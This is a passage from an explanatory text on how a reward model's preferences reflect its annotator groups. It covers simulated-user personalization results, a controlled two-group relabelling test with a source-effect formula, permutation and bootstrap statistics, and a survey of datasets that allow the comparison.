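A reward model can also follow its data closely and still serve some annotators badly. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated users in *PAFO*. In one of their two tests, each question had five responses, each in a different style, and each of 500 users always preferred one style. Of these users, 60% preferred academic style, 25% preferred business style, and 5% preferred each of the other three.

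An ordinary reward model, which didn't know which user it was predicting for, was right 78.8% of the time for users who preferred the two common styles. For the other users it was right only 31.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A short calculation explains why. Suppose the model simply ranks the styles by popularity. Each test pair sets a user's favourite style against one of the other four at random. For someone who likes a rare style, the model is wrong whenever the alternative is academic or business, and right about half the time when it is one of the other rare styles. Its accuracy is then

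(0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 25%.

Zhao and colleagues next used a personalised reward model, which receives a code for each user and examples of that user's past choices. Its accuracy was 69.7% for the minority and 78.4% for the majority. Two other personalised methods stayed between 30% and 34% for the minority. Further training the first model on minority users' data alone raised its accuracy to 82.7% for them but lowered it to 49.4% for everyone else.

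PAFO is designed to keep the benefits of both models. It trains a single reward model to reproduce the general model's reward gaps on majority users' pairs and the specialised model's gaps on minority users' pairs. The combined model reached 74.5% for the minority and 78.7% for the majority. Zhao and colleagues report a gain of 43 points for the minority over the ordinary reward model, but 38 of those points came from the personalised model they started with.

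In the second test, each of 100 users was a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. The researchers chose settings that put nearly all of each user's weight on one model, so each user was close to a copy of that model. Specialising again raised accuracy for the minority, from 70.3% to 86.7%, and lowered it for the majority, from 89.3% to 74.5%.

Real groups would almost certainly show smaller effects than simulated ones, because their members disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Simulated users are still useful for checking a test before applying it to people. If an experimenter gives two simulated groups opposite tastes and the test detects no difference between the resulting reward models, it won't detect a subtler difference between real groups.

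### A test that changes only the labels

A test of whether a reward model's preferences follow its annotators needs two groups to judge the same pairs of responses under the same instructions. The experimenter trains one reward model on each group's labels, keeping everything else identical. A shared pool of responses, as in the US–German experiment, isn't enough, because each group may judge a different part of the pool.

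The two training sets should also be the same size, with equal numbers of annotators and equal numbers of labels from each. Christian and colleagues found that reward models move further from their base model as they receive more data. If group A gave 100,000 labels and group B gave 10,000, the model trained on group B's labels would stay closer to the base model, which could easily be mistaken for a difference between the groups' preferences. For the same reason, finding no difference with a few thousand labels doesn't mean there is none. Repeating the training with a quarter, half and all of the data would show whether the two models are still moving apart.

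The test needs several base models because any one of them may already lean towards one group's preferences. Three from different families would be a reasonable minimum, given how differently Qwen behaved from Llama and Gemma. In each comparison, both groups' models should start from the same base. The experimenter should also repeat each training run with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. In Le and colleagues' experiments, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points across three seeds, so a one-point gap in a single run would be weak evidence of a real difference.

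Each model then predicts both groups' labels on prompts that neither model was trained on. Those labels should come from new members of each group, because a model can otherwise score well by learning the habits of the people whose labels it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models, for instance, were slightly less accurate at predicting the preferences of contractors whose labels weren't in the training data.

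### A worked example

Suppose the test gives these accuracies, which are invented.

| Reward model | Accuracy on group A's labels | Accuracy on group B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on group A | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Trained on group B | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The source effect is the average accuracy on the model's own group minus the average accuracy on the other group:

(0.68 + 0.67) / 2 − (0.62 + 0.63) / 2 = 0.675 − 0.625 = 0.05.

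Using all four numbers cancels out differences in how consistent each group's labels are and how well each model was trained. If group B's labels were less consistent, both models would do worse on them, which would lower one own-group figure and one cross-group figure. If model A were better trained, both its figures would rise, again one of each kind.

Le and colleagues' results show how misleading a single comparison can be. Their Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF was 24 points less accurate on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF than on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the model trained on that half was 20 points more accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF than on its own dataset. Applying the formula to all four accuracies gives a source effect of only 2.2 points. For UltraFeedback and the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, it gives 6.9 points. These figures include the effects of different prompts and responses, so they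 don't measure the influence of the annotators alone.

A source effect of 0.05 can represent a substantial disagreement. Imagine two ideal reward models, each of which always picks the response that most of its group prefers. The source effect is then

(share of pairs on which the groups' majorities differ) × (average gap between the groups' choice rates on those pairs).

If the majorities differ on a quarter of the pairs, and on those pairs 60% of group A but 40% of group B choose a given response, the result is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. If they differ on only 5% of the pairs, it drops to 0.01, which would be very hard to detect. *Value Drifts* found low contrast in values in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which is therefore a good reason not to pick test pairs from them at random. An experimenter could generate responses that differ on the values in question, as in the candidate-set experiment for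 Community Alignment, and use a small pilot to find pairs that divide the groups. The main test should use different annotators from the pilot, because otherwise pairs that divided the pilot's annotators by chance would exaggerate the effect.

The formula also shows that accuracy can miss differences in how widely two groups share a preference. If 90% of group A and 55% of group B prefer the same response, both ideal models pick it, and the 35-point gap adds nothing to the source effect. Comparing the Bradley–Terry loss as well would help, because it depends on the size of the reward gap each model gives the pair as well as which response the model ranks first.

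### Comparing the result with chance

The US–German experiment lacked a random control, which is needed to show how large a source effect chance alone can produce. To run this control, the experimenter pools all the annotators, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and repeats the whole procedure, including the training. Doing this many times gives the spread of source effects that would occur if group membership made no difference.

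Suppose the real split gives a source effect of 0.05, while 200 random splits give effects with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, and one of them reaches 0.05. Counting the real split as well, the p-value is (1 + 1) / (200 + 1), or about 0.01, so the real groups probably differ. If the standard deviation were 0.04, about 21 of the 200 random splits would reach 0.05, and the same result would be unremarkable.

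This takes a lot of compute, since 200 splits with three base models and three seeds would require 3,600 reward models. The experimenter could run the random splits with one base model and one seed, as long as they run the real comparison the same way. Averaging only the real result over three seeds would make the random spread look too wide. Twenty splits might be feasible for larger models, but the smallest possible p-value would then be 1/21, or about 0.048.

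A second calculation estimates how precise the 0.05 is. The experimenter randomly draws annotators from each group with replacement, includes all of a person's labels each time that person is drawn, and recalculates the source effect. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of plausible values. Drawing individual labels instead would make the range too narrow, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other.

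For example, suppose 100 people give 50 test labels each, and the correlation between one person's labels is 0.05. The 5,000 labels then carry about as much information as

5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 1,450

independent ones. Adding more people would therefore improve the estimate more than collecting the same number of extra labels from the people already taking part.

### Checking what a chatbot would do

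Accuracy on pairs may not predict how a chatbot trained on the reward model will behave. Training pushes the chatbot towards the highest-scoring responses, and two reward models can agree on most ordinary pairs but give their top scores to quite different answers.

A simple check is to generate several responses to each new prompt and have each reward model pick the one it prefers. Le and colleagues did this with sets of four responses from UltraFeedback, using models trained on a small model's labels without ANCHOR. They counted the response favoured by UltraFeedback's own labels as the best, which gave the model whose source was UltraFeedback an advantage. That model picked the best response 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for HelpSteer3, 44.2% for HH-RLHF's helpfulness half and 25% for guessing. The result confirms that preferences carry over from pairs to larger sets, but it doesn't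 show which model's choices people would like most.

When an experiment compares two groups, new members of both should judge the chosen responses without knowing which reward model picked them. If each group prefers the choices of the model trained on its own data, the models have learned something that matters to those groups. A language model could judge more responses more cheaply, but it shouldn't have supplied any of the training labels. It should also come from a different family than the base models, because reward models tend to favour text from models in their own family. The experimenter should check the language model's agreement with each group separately.

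### Which datasets allow the comparison

PRISM and UltraFeedback differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the labelling instructions, as well as in their annotators. Any of these differences could make a reward model trained on one dataset disagree with a reward model trained on the other, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the annotators, even with the same base model and equal numbers of pairs.

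Relabelling would solve most of this. GPT-4 could judge the responses to PRISM's opening prompts under the participants' instructions, and the experimenter could train one reward model on GPT-4's labels and another on the participants' labels. Later turns would be unsuitable because each participant's earlier ratings affected them. One difference would remain, since the participants knew what they wanted from their own prompts and GPT-4 would have to guess.

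Some existing datasets already contain judgements of the same responses by different groups.

| Dataset | Groups that can be compared | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | Only two people from each group per pair |
| Community Alignment, prompts with at least ten annotators | Age, gender or political groups within a country | The prepared prompts avoid politics and other contentious subjects |
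| DICES-350 | Age and ethnic groups in the United States | One reply per conversation, so no pairs, and only 350 conversations |
| US–German ratings | Gender, political, ethnic and national groups | Each person rated only five of the 1,761 items |

MultiPref and Community Alignment are the most suitable datasets for training reward models, but both are small for this purpose. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, and Community Alignment's shared prompts would supply about 7,700, at three per prompt. Christian and colleagues' smallest training set had 13,000 comparisons, and they needed about 100,000 to overcome most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. A reward model trained on either dataset could therefore stay close to its base model even if the groups disagree.

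The same two-by-two comparison would work on DICES-350 with models that predict whether a rater will call a reply unsafe. The dataset's main advantage is that every rater judged every conversation, so an experimenter can split the raters at random and both halves will have judged the same conversations. This is harder with MultiPref, where each pair has only four annotators, so a random half of all the annotators would have labelled some pairs several times and others not at all.
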